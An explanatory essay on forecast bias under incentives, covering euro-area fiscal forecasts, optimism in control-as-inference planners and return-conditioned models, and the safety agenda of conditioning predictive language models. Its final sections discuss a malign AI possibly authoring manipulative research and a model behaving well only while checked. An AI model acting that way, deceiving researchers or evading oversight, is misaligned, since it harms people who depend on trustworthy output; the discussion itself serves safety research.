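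Gilbert and de Jong (2014), in *Does the Stability and Growth Pact induce a bias in the EC's fiscal forecasts?*, describe how the EU monitors deficits. Every year each government submits a budget forecast for the coming four years, and the European Commission compares it with its own forecast. If the Commission thinks that an excessive deficit exists or may occur, it informs the Council, where the national governments sit, and the Council decides whether to open an "excessive deficit procedure". A government in the procedure has to show that its deficit is falling. Governments that fail to comply can be fined 0.2% of GDP, but only if they are euro members.

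Whether a deficit "may occur" is a matter of prediction, so a government could avoid action against it by forecasting a small one. The Commission's own forecast was only a partial safeguard, because its staff could not forecast every country's budget without information from the officials whose budgets they were judging.

### The size of the bias

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) expanded the data and focused on 17 European countries with at least ten years of forecasts, mostly from 1999 to 2011. Positive numbers in the table mean the forecast was too optimistic.

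| Average forecast minus outcome | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, 33 countries, % of GDP (Frankel) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Budget balance, 17 European countries, % of GDP (Frankel and Schreger) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Economic growth, 33 countries, percentage points (Frankel) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Governments outside the euro area were over-optimistic too. American and British forecasts made three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP. That is about equal to the two countries' average deficits, so in effect they kept predicting that their deficits would disappear. The euro area's limit can't explain these errors, but the question is whether it made forecasts within the euro area even more over-optimistic.

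Euro membership alone made no significant difference once Frankel and Schreger allowed for the state of the economy and the current deficit. The difference appeared among governments that were already over the limit. Their main regression explains the forecast error by

error = b₀ + b₁·gap + b₂·balance + b₃·over + b₄·euro + b₅·(euro × gap) + b₆·(euro × over) + year effect.

Here "gap" is how far output is above its trend, "balance" is the current budget balance, "over" equals 1 if the latest deficit exceeded 3% of GDP, and "euro" equals 1 for euro members. The year effect removes shocks common to all the countries. The coefficient of interest, b₆, measures how much more over-optimism is associated with being over the limit inside the euro area than outside it.

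In one-year-ahead forecasts, a deficit over 3% of GDP added 1.80% of GDP to the error inside the euro area, compared with 0.03% outside it, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference, b₆, is 1.77% of GDP. At two years ahead b₆ rises to 2.16%, though that estimate is less certain.

Deficit forecasts also cluster within the 3% limit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a euro government forecast a deficit above 3% two years ahead only once, while the distribution of actual deficits showed no break at 3%. From 1999 to 2007, euro governments forecast breaches less often than other European governments, even though they breached the limit more often. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries that were over the limit kept predicting every year that they would return below it, until the crisis of 2010.

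The regression can't show whether the 3% limit itself matters or only the size of the deficit. When Frankel and Schreger also let the effect of deficit size differ inside the euro area, b₆ at one year fell to 0.2 and was no longer statistically significant. Governments with large deficits are mostly the ones over 3%, so the data can't separate the two effects. Either way, euro governments with large deficits made much more optimistic forecasts than other governments with large deficits.

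### Why the forecast moves

Suppose a finance ministry expects a deficit of 4% of GDP next year and the limit is 3%. It could cut spending or raise taxes by 1% of GDP, which voters would notice at once. It could also assume faster growth. Frankel finds that each point of growth beyond the forecast improves the budget balance by about half a point, so raising the growth forecast by two points would lower the forecast deficit to about 3%. Nobody would lose a benefit, and the forecast couldn't be proven wrong until the end of the year, when the government could blame events outside its control.

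Because the distorted forecast puts the deficit at 3%, painful cuts seem unnecessary, so the government doesn't make them and the real deficit stays at 4%. The limit was supposed to restrain borrowing, but it has removed the warning that borrowing was too high. Similarly, the penalty in the earlier toy example lowered the stated probability of harm without making harm any rarer.

Frankel found that in the five years before countries joined the euro, their growth forecasts were too optimistic but their budget forecasts showed no such bias. He interprets this to mean that they had to meet the deficit target in their actual accounts, not just in their forecasts, to be admitted, so they changed their budgets, or at least the figures they reported. After they joined, the threat of a fine was much less convincing.

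A limit adjusted for the business cycle doesn't solve the problem. It allows larger deficits in a slump, which makes economic sense, but someone has to judge how much of a deficit is due to the slump. A government that misses its target can say that the whole shortfall is temporary, and even years later economists often can't determine whether it was.

Other budget rules have had different effects. Among euro countries with deficits above 3% of GDP, Frankel and Schreger found less forecast bias where national law contained a strong budget-balance rule. Canada overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, which Frankel suggests was meant to reduce the risk of missing a balanced-budget target. A forecaster has reason to be pessimistic if a shortfall will be punished, but optimistic if a good forecast is enough to avoid punishment. Frankel also points out that a rule can make forecasts worse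 and still restrain spending to some extent.

### Booms, bad luck and broken promises

Officials are also more overoptimistic in good times. For every 1% that output was above trend, European budget forecasts were too optimistic by a further 0.6% of GDP at one year ahead and 1.9% at three years. Frankel and Schreger's regression controls for this, and the extra bias of euro governments over the limit remains. Their measure of a boom partly reflects hindsight because it uses later data, but they report generally similar results when they use recent growth instead. Booms and the Pact are still hard to separate completely, because in Frankel's earlier study the additional optimism of countries under the Pact came mainly during booms.

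Honest mistakes about growth could also explain the optimism, as could the financial crisis, which hit several euro countries especially hard. Gilbert and de Jong offer the best test of both explanations. They studied the Commission's spring forecasts of the current year's budget balance for 27 EU countries from 2001 to 2012. To measure the effect of breaching the 3% limit, they used only the variation in breaches that could be predicted from figures published a year earlier, such as the country's budget record and its current account. A simple comparison of years with and without a breach would have been misleading, because an unexpected slump both pushes the deficit over the limit and makes the forecast look too optimistic.

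When a euro government could expect a deficit above 3% of GDP, the Commission's forecast was too optimistic by about 1.3% of GDP. Outside the euro area, the bias was not significant. The estimate allows for surprises in growth, the cost of bank rescues and lasting differences between countries. Allowing for elections hardly changed it, even though forecasts for years with a planned election were more optimistic by about 0.8% of GDP. If governments used inflated growth forecasts to hide deficits, allowing for growth surprises probably removes part of the effect, so 1.3% may be too low.

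The bias for euro countries appears both before and after 2008. The contrast with countries outside the euro is less certain, because their estimated bias before the crisis was about as large, though too imprecise to count as evidence of a bias.

A more charitable explanation is that governments intended to meet their forecasts. A budget forecast is partly a plan, and a ministry may set an ambitious target that parliament and the spending departments then fail to meet. Governments over the limit have to promise the largest cuts, so they can fall short by more. Gilbert and de Jong use spring forecasts for the same year, which weakens this explanation because most of the year's measures are known by then. It may account for more of the error in forecasts made two or three years ahead. Under either explanation, the forecast is a poor guide to the actual deficit because it describes what the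 government is supposed to achieve.

### Giving the forecast to someone else

The usual remedy is to take the forecast away from the people who benefit from changing it. An independent fiscal institution is a public body that produces the economic forecast behind the budget, or checks the finance ministry's version, while elected politicians still decide on taxes and spending. A government can still choose a 5% deficit, but it is harder to present that deficit as 3%.

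Frankel holds up Chile as an example to follow. Since 2000 its government has set a target for the budget, and it may run a larger deficit than the target only when output is below trend or the price of copper, its main export, is below its ten-year trend. Two panels of experts make those judgements. Chile saved most of its extra revenue during the copper boom of 2003–08, although the policy was so unpopular that the government's poll ratings fell. It therefore had money to spend when recession came in 2009.

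Frankel also notes that Chile's one-year budget forecasts were too pessimistic by 1.4% of GDP on average. But that average covers 1977 to 2009, and most of those years came before the panels existed, so it is weak evidence about whether the panels worked.

EU law has required euro countries since 2013 to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. The European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) counts 31 independent fiscal institutions. Five produce the economic forecast and 14 endorse the government's, while those in Finland and France only assess it. An EU directive of April 2024 adds rules on the institutions' independence and compulsory tasks. According to Grevesmühl's *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play*, it also requires governments to "comply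 or explain", which means they must either follow an institution's assessment or justify their refusal.

### Whether independent forecasts reduced the bias

In Frankel and Schreger's data, the bias in one-year-ahead forecasts by euro governments over the deficit limit was smaller by about 2.7% of GDP if an independent institution in their country published its own budget forecasts. The governments had no legal duty to use those forecasts, but may have been embarrassed to publish inflated ones when others were available for comparison. Gilbert and de Jong also found signs of a smaller bias where an independent body made forecasts. Both papers warn that countries which care about honest budgets may be more likely to set up such a body.

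Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026), in *Does oversight pay off?*, reduce this problem by using differences in when countries introduced their institutions. Across 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019, errors in growth forecasts fell within two years of an institution's creation, while errors in revenue and spending forecasts took four to five years. The delay fits the idea that governments change their habits only after repeated public scrutiny, but a country that reformed other parts of its budget process at the same time could show a similar pattern.

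Other results on fiscal councils are less encouraging. Cronin and McQuinn (2020), in *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?*, cite a 2019 evaluation by Beetsma and colleagues that found the councils had no meaningful effect on errors in growth forecasts. They also cite work by Commission staff which found that the councils had made forecasts less optimistic but not more accurate.

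Cronin and McQuinn's own data run from 2013 to 2018, after the main reforms. In those years both governments and the Commission were too pessimistic about growth. This is a real change from the earlier studies, since over-optimistic growth forecasts had been an important source of over-optimistic budgets, but it doesn't prove that the remedy worked. Europe was recovering from a deep slump, and growth may have been stronger than forecasters expected. Cronin and McQuinn also did not examine deficit forecasts. Forecasters who expected criticism only for optimism may also have erred toward pessimism, as Canada's may have done, which is safer for the public finances but still a bias.

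Moving the forecast to an international body does not necessarily remove political bias. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, studied deficit forecasts for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007 and found that those of the European Commission and the OECD shared some of the problems of the governments' own forecasts. Outside forecasters need private information from national officials, and using it can introduce the officials' political bias into their forecasts.

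National institutions are closer to the information but often small, with a median staff of 6.5 according to the Commission's report. Finance ministries often have a strong influence over who leads them. Only about half of the institutions endorse or assess the budget forecast as well as the economic one, so elsewhere a ministry can accept a realistic growth forecast and still overestimate tax receipts.

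Endorsement is also a fairly loose test. *European Fiscal Monitor, Summer 2025* (EU IFIs, 2025) reports that the national institutions broadly judged official growth and inflation forecasts plausible. Forecasts that are half a percentage point too high every year could each be judged plausible, and the bias would show up only in the long-run average.

Politicians can also manipulate what an independent forecaster has to assume. Frankel gives the example of American legislators who passed tax cuts with expiry dates while openly saying they meant to extend them. The expiry dates forced the Congressional Budget Office to publish a baseline forecast showing only a limited loss of revenue.

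## Planning by assuming success

Euro-area finance ministries could bring a forecast deficit under the limit by assuming the growth they needed. Similarly, a planning algorithm, which chooses actions by predicting their outcomes, can come to assume good luck when it works out what to do by supposing that it has already succeeded.

### Control as inference

Planners usually separate prediction from choice. A model gives the dynamics, which are the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the planner searches for the actions with the highest expected reward. Control as inference, which Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, treats both as a single problem of probabilistic inference, so that researchers can apply the many existing tools for approximate inference.

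The method adds a yes-or-no variable O to every step, which marks the step as "optimal" with probability

P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)),

where r is the reward. A probability can't exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them ensures this without changing the result. In fact the inference comes out the same even if nobody bothers, and *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) calls the oversized "probabilities" harmless for that reason. The planner then supposes that every step was optimal and infers which actions probably led there.

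A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a trajectory, given that every step was optimal, is proportional to

(probability of its transitions under the dynamics) × exp(total reward).

This is the earlier reweighting formula with β = 1. It works well when each action has only one possible result. The first factor is then the same for every possible trajectory, so the trajectory with the highest reward is also the most probable.

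In a random environment, a trajectory can earn a high reward through good actions or good luck, and conditioning on success makes both more probable. Levine shows that this conditioning changes the predicted dynamics of the environment from p(s′ | s, a) to p(s′ | s, a, every step optimal).

The change shows up in the backup, the formula that planners use to work backwards from the last step to the first. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) the value of being in state s. The ordinary backup is

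Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

where E averages over the possible next states. Conditioning on optimality gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)].

The exponential gives very good outcomes far more weight than their probability justifies. By Jensen's inequality, the second formula never gives a lower value than the first, and the two are equal only if the value of the next state is certain. Any error is therefore optimistic. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes this optimism as an artefact of exact inference.

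### A safe action and a gamble

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives a reward of 5 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is 0.5, so a planner that maximises expected reward takes the safe action.

Under the conditioned backup the safe action is still worth 1, but the gamble is worth

log(0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰) = log(14.84 + 0.9) ≈ 2.76.

The gamble now looks almost three times as good as the safe action, although its average reward is half as large. The conditioned model also gives the lucky outcome a probability of 14.84 / 15.74, or about 94%.

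Subtracting 5 from every reward makes it easier to see why. The safe action then has a reward of −4, so it is labelled "optimal" with probability e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. A winning gamble has a reward of 0 and is always labelled optimal, while a losing one almost never is, so the gamble is labelled optimal 10.6% of the time. The gamble is therefore more likely than the safe action to be labelled optimal, and nearly every gamble with the label is a win.

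The 94% is right only for gambles labelled optimal, just as the earlier figure was right only for drivers who keep the safety rule. If the gamble that the planner is about to take has a 10% chance of success, forecasting 10% gives an expected Brier score of 0.09, and forecasting 94% raises it by 0.71.

Levine describes the method as letting the planner control the dynamics as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. The gamble fits this description. If the lucky outcome really had a 94% chance, the gamble would return 4.714 on average. The penalty for raising the chance from 10% to 94%, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 1.958. Subtracting it leaves 2.756, the inferred value of the gamble.

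The penalty for assuming a disaster away is especially small when the disaster is rare. Suppose another action gives a reward of 2 with probability 90% and a reward of −100 with probability 10%. Its expected value is −8.2, but its inferred value is about 1.89, so the planner prefers it to the safe action. The penalty for assuming the disaster away is only 0.105, however large the disaster is. Levine warns that such policies can have disastrous results in practice.

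### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair holds the dynamics and the starting state at their true probabilities and lets only the policy change. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The planner looks for the policy whose trajectories come closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the trajectories conditioned on success. The true dynamics appear on both sides and cancel, so the planner maximises expected reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The backup uses the ordinary average, r + E[V].

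Both versions choose an action with probability proportional to exp(Q), which gives these results for the gamble:

| | Conditioned on success | Dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the gamble | 2.76 | 0.5 |
| Predicted chance of the lucky outcome | 94% | 10% |
| Chance of choosing the gamble | 85% | 38% |
| Average reward actually earned | 0.57 | 0.81 |

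Tossing a coin to choose between the two actions would earn 0.75, so the conditioned planner does worse than the coin.

The repaired planner still gambles too often because the entropy term rewards variety. Developers can reduce this by lowering β, which planning researchers call the temperature. At β = 0.1, the repaired planner gambles less than 1% of the time. Lowering β makes the conditioned planner worse, however. At β = 0.1, it assigns the gamble a value of 4.77 in the original units and takes it almost every time.

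Levine calls the repair "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from the simple recipe of writing down a model and conditioning on success. The repair works because of this departure, which lets the goal shape the actions while the evidence alone determines the dynamics. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) uses the same restriction. It also examines an approximation without the restriction, in which the inferred dynamics are again biased towards high-value states.

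*Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) derives what the unrepaired planner optimises, using a family of planners with a parameter η. When η is close to 0, the planner minimises roughly the average cost plus η/2 times the variance of the cost, so it avoids risk if η is positive and seeks risk if η is negative. Levine's repair corresponds to η = 0, and exact conditioning is the limit as η falls to −1. If the environment is deterministic, every η gives the same policy.

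Seeking risk is not always a mistake, and Ito and Kashima note that it can help a learning system explore. But a person who likes long shots doesn't need a false forecast to act on that preference, and neither does a person who hates getting wet.

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) argue in *What type of inference is planning?* that planning is a distinct type of inference, and that the types researchers had used before are adequate only when the environment has little randomness. Their version picks the best policy instead of averaging over actions, but it maximises expected reward only as its risk parameter λ approaches zero. At λ = 1 it still gives the gamble a value of 2.76, so picking the best policy does not by itself remove the optimism about luck.

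Experiments with these corrections have had mixed results. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) tests plain conditioning on a maze in which the planner sees only nearby squares and has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The plain planner succeeded in 4% of 100 episodes, and a planner with a correction taken from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues succeeded in 89%. The main difficulty in that maze is finding things and acting in the right order, so the result is weak evidence about how either planner handles luck. In a second maze, where moves could fail at random, the plain planner took a safe option every time and earned 0.33, while the corrected one averaged 0.18. *Not all uncertainty is alike* provides a clearer case. It applies the exponential formula to a task with randomly drifting rewards, and the resulting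 agent does substantially worse than one that never explores.

### Asking a sequence model for a high return

The same fault appears in models with no explicit planner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that train a model on records of past behaviour to predict the next action from the current situation and the return, which is the total reward that followed. To use the model, a developer enters a high return and carries out whatever action the model predicts. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021. These methods are attractive because they train by ordinary prediction, which is more stable than many other ways of learning to act.

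The predicted action is what people or programs typically did in the cases that turned out well, but some of those cases turned out well by luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) demonstrated this problem in *You Can't Count on Luck*. The problem did not show up in earlier tests because they mostly used simulated robots and Atari games in which chance plays little part.

Their simplest task has three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles. The training data come from a policy that picks each action a third of the time. Among the records with a return of 1, two thirds used the sure action and one third used a gamble that loses 2.5 on average. A model asked for a return of 1 copies those proportions, so it earns

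(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) ≈ −0.17.

More data cannot help, because the model has already learned the correct proportions. Once the records are restricted to a return of 1, they no longer show how often the same gamble lost.

Paster and colleagues also built two harder tasks:

- In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that 20% of the time it fails to place a needed piece in the rightmost column. The model can win reliably by playing well, or it can stack four pieces on the right and hope. Half of the training games came from a near-perfect player and half from a player who only stacked.
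- In a short version of the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appear at random and the player earns 1 for making a 128 tile. The data mix games by a trained expert with games by a random player.

They compared a Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and with their own remedy, ESPER. The best possible average score is 1 on every task.

| Task | Conditioned on return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
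|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure of 0.80 for return conditioning is doubtful, because the paper's text puts it at no more than 0.2 and a simpler network trained the same way scored 0.24. If it is right, return conditioning beat conservative Q-learning at that game. The other two tasks show the fault more clearly. In the game 2048, training on all five million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve the return-conditioned model.

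Paster and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, a model can reliably achieve the goal it is given if and only if conditioning on that goal leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged. That is, given the history and the action, knowing that the goal was reached must not help predict what the environment did next. A high return usually fails this condition because it is evidence of good luck.

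ESPER changes the goal so that it does not depend on luck. It sorts the records into clusters, training the clustering so that the cluster labels do not help a second model predict the environment's next state. It then replaces each record's return with the average return of its cluster. In the gambling task, a cluster could hold all the records that used the same action. Every record of the losing gamble would then have a return of −2.5, even where the gamble won, and a model asked for a return of 1 would take the sure action. ESPER still depends on a good model of the dynamics, and its training is sensitive to the settings that developers choose.

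### When imitating success improves a policy

Developers still use success conditioning widely. They collect attempts at a task, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Many language models go through a step like this, such as training on answers that turned out to be correct. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that the exact version of this procedure never lowers the success rate.

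The proof starts from Bayes' rule. Among successful attempts, the probability of an action in a given state is

new probability = old probability × (success rate after that action / overall success rate from that state).

Actions that succeed more often than average become more common, and the others become rarer. Russo's main result is that three quantities are equal in every state: the relative improvement from switching to the new probabilities at that step, the size of the policy change (measured by the chi-squared divergence), and the "action-influence". Action-influence is the standard deviation of the success rates across actions divided by their mean, with the result squared.

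The equality also explains why the method can be slow. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the old policy picks each half the time. The new policy picks them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always picking the better option would have raised it to 50.5%. A developer can see this failure by comparing the old and new policies, which hardly differ.

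This seems to contradict the results on return conditioning, but the difference lies in what counts as success. Take the safe action and the gamble again, with a policy that starts by choosing each half the time. To make success match average reward, Russo would rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and use each one as the probability of labelling that attempt a success. The safe action then succeeds 20% of the time and the gamble 10%. Other definitions give different policies:

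| What counts as success | Chance of choosing the gamble | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 50% | 0.75 |
| Probability of success equal to reward / 5 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Reward of at least 1 | 9% | 0.95 |
| Reward of 5 | 100% | 0.50 |

A threshold of 1 does better than the faithful definition because it separates the two actions more sharply, but a threshold of 5 selects for lucky outcomes. Russo finds the same pattern in a simulation with 100 options, of which 99 have volatile rewards averaging 0.5 and one reliably gives about 0.9. Raising the threshold improves the policy at first, but eventually it favours the volatile options and makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

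Control as inference also fits this account. It defines success with an "optimal" label, and conditioning on that label makes it more common. In the gamble example, with 5 subtracted from each reward, the label's frequency rises from 6.2% under random choice to 9.3%. But the label's probability is exponential in the reward, which makes it a poor stand-in for average reward, so the policy produces the label more often even though the average reward falls.

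Russo's guarantee applies only to the actions and does not extend to the forecast. Successful records contain "lucky draws" from the environment, which a policy cannot reproduce by imitating the actions. An estimate of the gamble's odds based only on successful attempts would therefore be wrong, even under the faithful definition of success.

The problem disappears when the environment is deterministic, and Russo points out that text generation is. When a language model picks a word, the next state is the old text with that word added. If success depends only on the finished text, as it does for a mathematics problem, the model has no lucky outcomes to imitate. But Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks in which chance matters, because the model does not control the other person's replies. A model trained to predict both sides of conversations that ended well would learn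 to expect friendlier replies than people usually give.

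## Conditioning language models treated as predictors of the world

A base model learns from text of nearly every kind, so it should predict people better than a model that has seen only conversations that ended well. Some AI safety researchers hope to get useful work from a base model without changing how it predicts, by conditioning it on text that a trustworthy expert probably wrote. This plan relies on accurate predictions, so for these researchers a rule that distorts the predictions is a safety problem.

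### One model, many characters

Before language models worked well, writers on AI safety mostly argued about three designs, which the blog post *janus simulators* describes. An agent pursues a goal, such as stopping global warming, without further help. A genie carries out an order, such as sending an angry letter to the coal industry, and waits for the next one. An oracle answers questions. In September 2022, a writer known as janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that language models such as OpenAI's GPT series are none of these.

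A base model takes some text and outputs a probability for each word that could come next. A program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. On janus's account, the model resembles the laws of physics, and the characters in its text resemble people who live under those laws. A student's failure on an exam is not evidence of a flaw in the laws of physics. Likewise, a wrong answer from a language model shows only that this prompt produced a character who answered wrongly. Another prompt might produce one who knows the subject.

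Training on text rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose 70% of the people who write a certain kind of forum post get a fact wrong. Log loss is lowest if the model gives the wrong version a probability of 70%, even if the model has all the information needed to correct the error.

The essay also claims that skill at prediction is independent of the aims of whatever the model predicts. A good predictor can produce saints, swindlers, fools and experts, up to the limit of its own ability. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think this claim "seems basically right" and build a safety plan on it.

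Critics object that the word "simulator" suggests a step-by-step replay of the process that produced the text. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and print the product before the primes, but a model that predicts the primes has to factor the product. Hubinger and colleagues prefer the term "predictive model". They also doubt that a capable model could imitate an author in isolation, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. They expect the model to represent the author's surroundings in some detail and distant events more roughly.

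The view that a language model is a predictor of the world is a hypothesis about how it works. The model could instead be a loose collection of rules of thumb, or an agent with aims of its own that predicts well only because training rewards it.

### The camera and the world behind it

Hubinger and colleagues start from a thought experiment in which a model predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Its prediction is the same whether the diamond stays in place or a thief takes it and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera. A language model's "camera" is the whole procedure that turns the world into training data. People write things, some of their writing reaches the internet, and developers collect, filter and process part of that to produce the data the model predicts.

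Conditioning a predictive model on an observation leads it to infer the observation's hidden causes. For example, if someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. The inferred cause also depends on what else the model has learned. If the prompt states that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one that has learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

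A user can condition only on observations, such as the existence of a certain text, and not on facts. Hubinger and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). The model generated text stating that there is no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what a paper with that title would have contained at the time. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to a group that works on the problem, the output contained a claim to a full solution. The new prompt selected for documents that claim to solve the problem, and many such documents could be wrong. The model had been altered by post-training, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about base models.

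Future dates cause a similar problem, because a user who asks for research from 2050 might get a present-day author's idea of it. Hubinger and colleagues asked another GPT-3.5 model whether newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. Its answers were erratic, since it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snowy weather in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively conclude that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

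Developers could label every training document with its true date and web address, so that users can condition on those labels. They could also train on documents in date order, so that each step is a forecast of later text. Users can also condition on extra observations to make unwanted explanations less likely. For example, a textbook that is still online days after 1 April, with news coverage and signed endorsements from researchers, is unlikely to be an April Fools' joke.

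"Conditioning Predictive Models" proposes having the model predict the work of people doing useful research, without interference from powerful AI systems. Its safety argument depends on accurate prediction because the user's main protection is who the predicted author is. If the model misjudges who would have written a text, that protection fails and the user may not notice.

They also think that prediction is an unusually easy goal to train into a model. A model that already represents the world needs little extra information to specify "predict the next piece of text", whereas "satisfy human preferences" needs a long specification. A complicated target makes training more likely to produce a system that has some simpler aim and behaves well only while people are checking. But the model still has to learn exactly which camera it is predicting, and they are unsure how simple that is.

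### When good work suggests an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 model write an article called "The future of AI". The article was bland and ended with the byline "an AI writer". When they asked for the byline at the start, the model gave the name Sophia. They suggest that the article's style may have made an AI author more probable. They also suggest that post-training may have biased the model, or that AI-written articles may typically have the byline at the end.

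High quality can have the same effect. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly the work of human players in 1990, but of a computer by 2022. A model conditioned on exceptionally good research may likewise predict that an AI produced it.

Suppose the model gives a 0.1% chance that a malign AI already exists, and that this AI could and would put the requested text online. The rest is Bayes' rule:

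| Chance that people would produce the requested work | Chance that the AI wrote it, given that it exists |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% |

A perfectly calibrated model would give these figures too. The danger comes from asking for something that people are very unlikely to produce. A rule against the byline "an AI writer" would remove the warning without changing the likely source of the text.

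The user is then reading the model's best guess at what a malign AI would publish, perhaps a "solution" designed to manipulate researchers. Hubinger and colleagues argue that even a model far less capable than that AI could produce a dangerous imitation, just as a human expert who did their best to act like a malign AI would be a bad adviser. The training data need not contain any such AI, since the model only has to assign some probability to its existence.

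The result depends heavily on how likely the AI would be to supply the text. If only one in a hundred such AIs would do so, the 50% in the table falls to about 1%. But the argument still applies to requests that are improbable enough.

### Conditions that favour a human author

As a remedy, Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on events that would leave less AI in the world, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, a slump in AI research, or even a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. Such events make it less likely that anyone builds a powerful AI later, but they don't rule out that one already exists and is forging the news reports.

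Adding unlikely conditions can also raise the chance of an AI author. Suppose people have a 10% chance of producing the work, which put the chance of an AI author at 1% in the table. If the user adds a war that has a 1% chance of happening to the conditions, the probability that the war happens and people produce the work is only 0.1%. This brings the chance of an AI author back to 50%, assuming that the AI can fake the war as well.

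Their other proposals each have a cost:

- Developers could train only on old data, from a time when a malign AI was less likely to exist. The model then misses recent knowledge, and the user can't ask about the future.
- The user could condition on every major laboratory adopting a safe way to build AI. If an AI did write the text, it would more probably be a trustworthy one. But somebody has to know which methods are safe.
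- Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict it. Some would slip through, and a malign AI could persuade people to write on its behalf.
- The user could split a large task into many small requests, each of which people could plausibly fulfil.

Splitting the task across several runs accumulates the risk from each run. If each run has an independent 1% chance of predicting a malign AI, the chance that at least one of 100 runs does so is about 63%. The risk doesn't grow like this if the model's probabilities are close to 0% or 100% and only the user is uncertain. The runs also have to stay separate. If the user feeds a year's worth of predicted research into the next prompt, the model's prediction has to account for that research appearing overnight.

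The most practical advice is for users to try a series of increasingly demanding prompts and stop when the answers no longer improve, because a more ambitious prompt would then add risk without improving quality. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the method is limited, because if no conceivable group of people could do the work, an accurate model will predict that an AI did it. They also worry about predictions that influence their own outcomes.

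### Reward training as a Bayesian update

A prompt fixes particular words, so developers can't use one to directly express a condition that many different texts satisfy, such as "people would rate this text as helpful". They can express it as a reward instead.

The best distribution is then given by the reweighting formula of Korbak and colleagues, p′(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, for which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives

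r(x) = β log p′(x) − β log p(x) + β log Z.

Let q be any distribution that training might produce. Putting this expression for r into the quantity that training maximises gives

average reward − β · KL(q, p) = β log Z − β · KL(q, p′),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Z doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero when q equals p′ and positive otherwise. The best choice is therefore q = p′.

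If the reward r is β times the logarithm of the probability that a rater approves the text, then exp(r/β) is that probability, and p′ is the original model conditioned on the rater's approval. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write answers A and B, and raters approve A 90% of the time and B 30% of the time. After training, the model should write A 75% of the time and B 25%.

Korbak and colleagues point out that developers can also approximate such a target without retraining the model. The simplest method is to generate texts and throw away the unacceptable ones, but this is slow if acceptable texts are rare.

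Reward training can go wrong because the reward describes the wrong target or because training fails to reach the target. Human preferences are an uncertain target, since raters in two studies agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

When training stops short of the target p′, the model tends to lose variety. Suppose p′ divides its probability equally between two kinds of answer, and the trained model q gives only one kind. KL(q, p′) is then log 2, or about 0.69, which a small gain elsewhere could outweigh. Ordinary text prediction measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the data to the model, so the penalty is infinite if the model gives half of the real texts no probability.

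Hubinger and colleagues say that, in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. They cite an experiment in which the penalty raised the score from the reward model, which stands in for human raters, but not the true reward.

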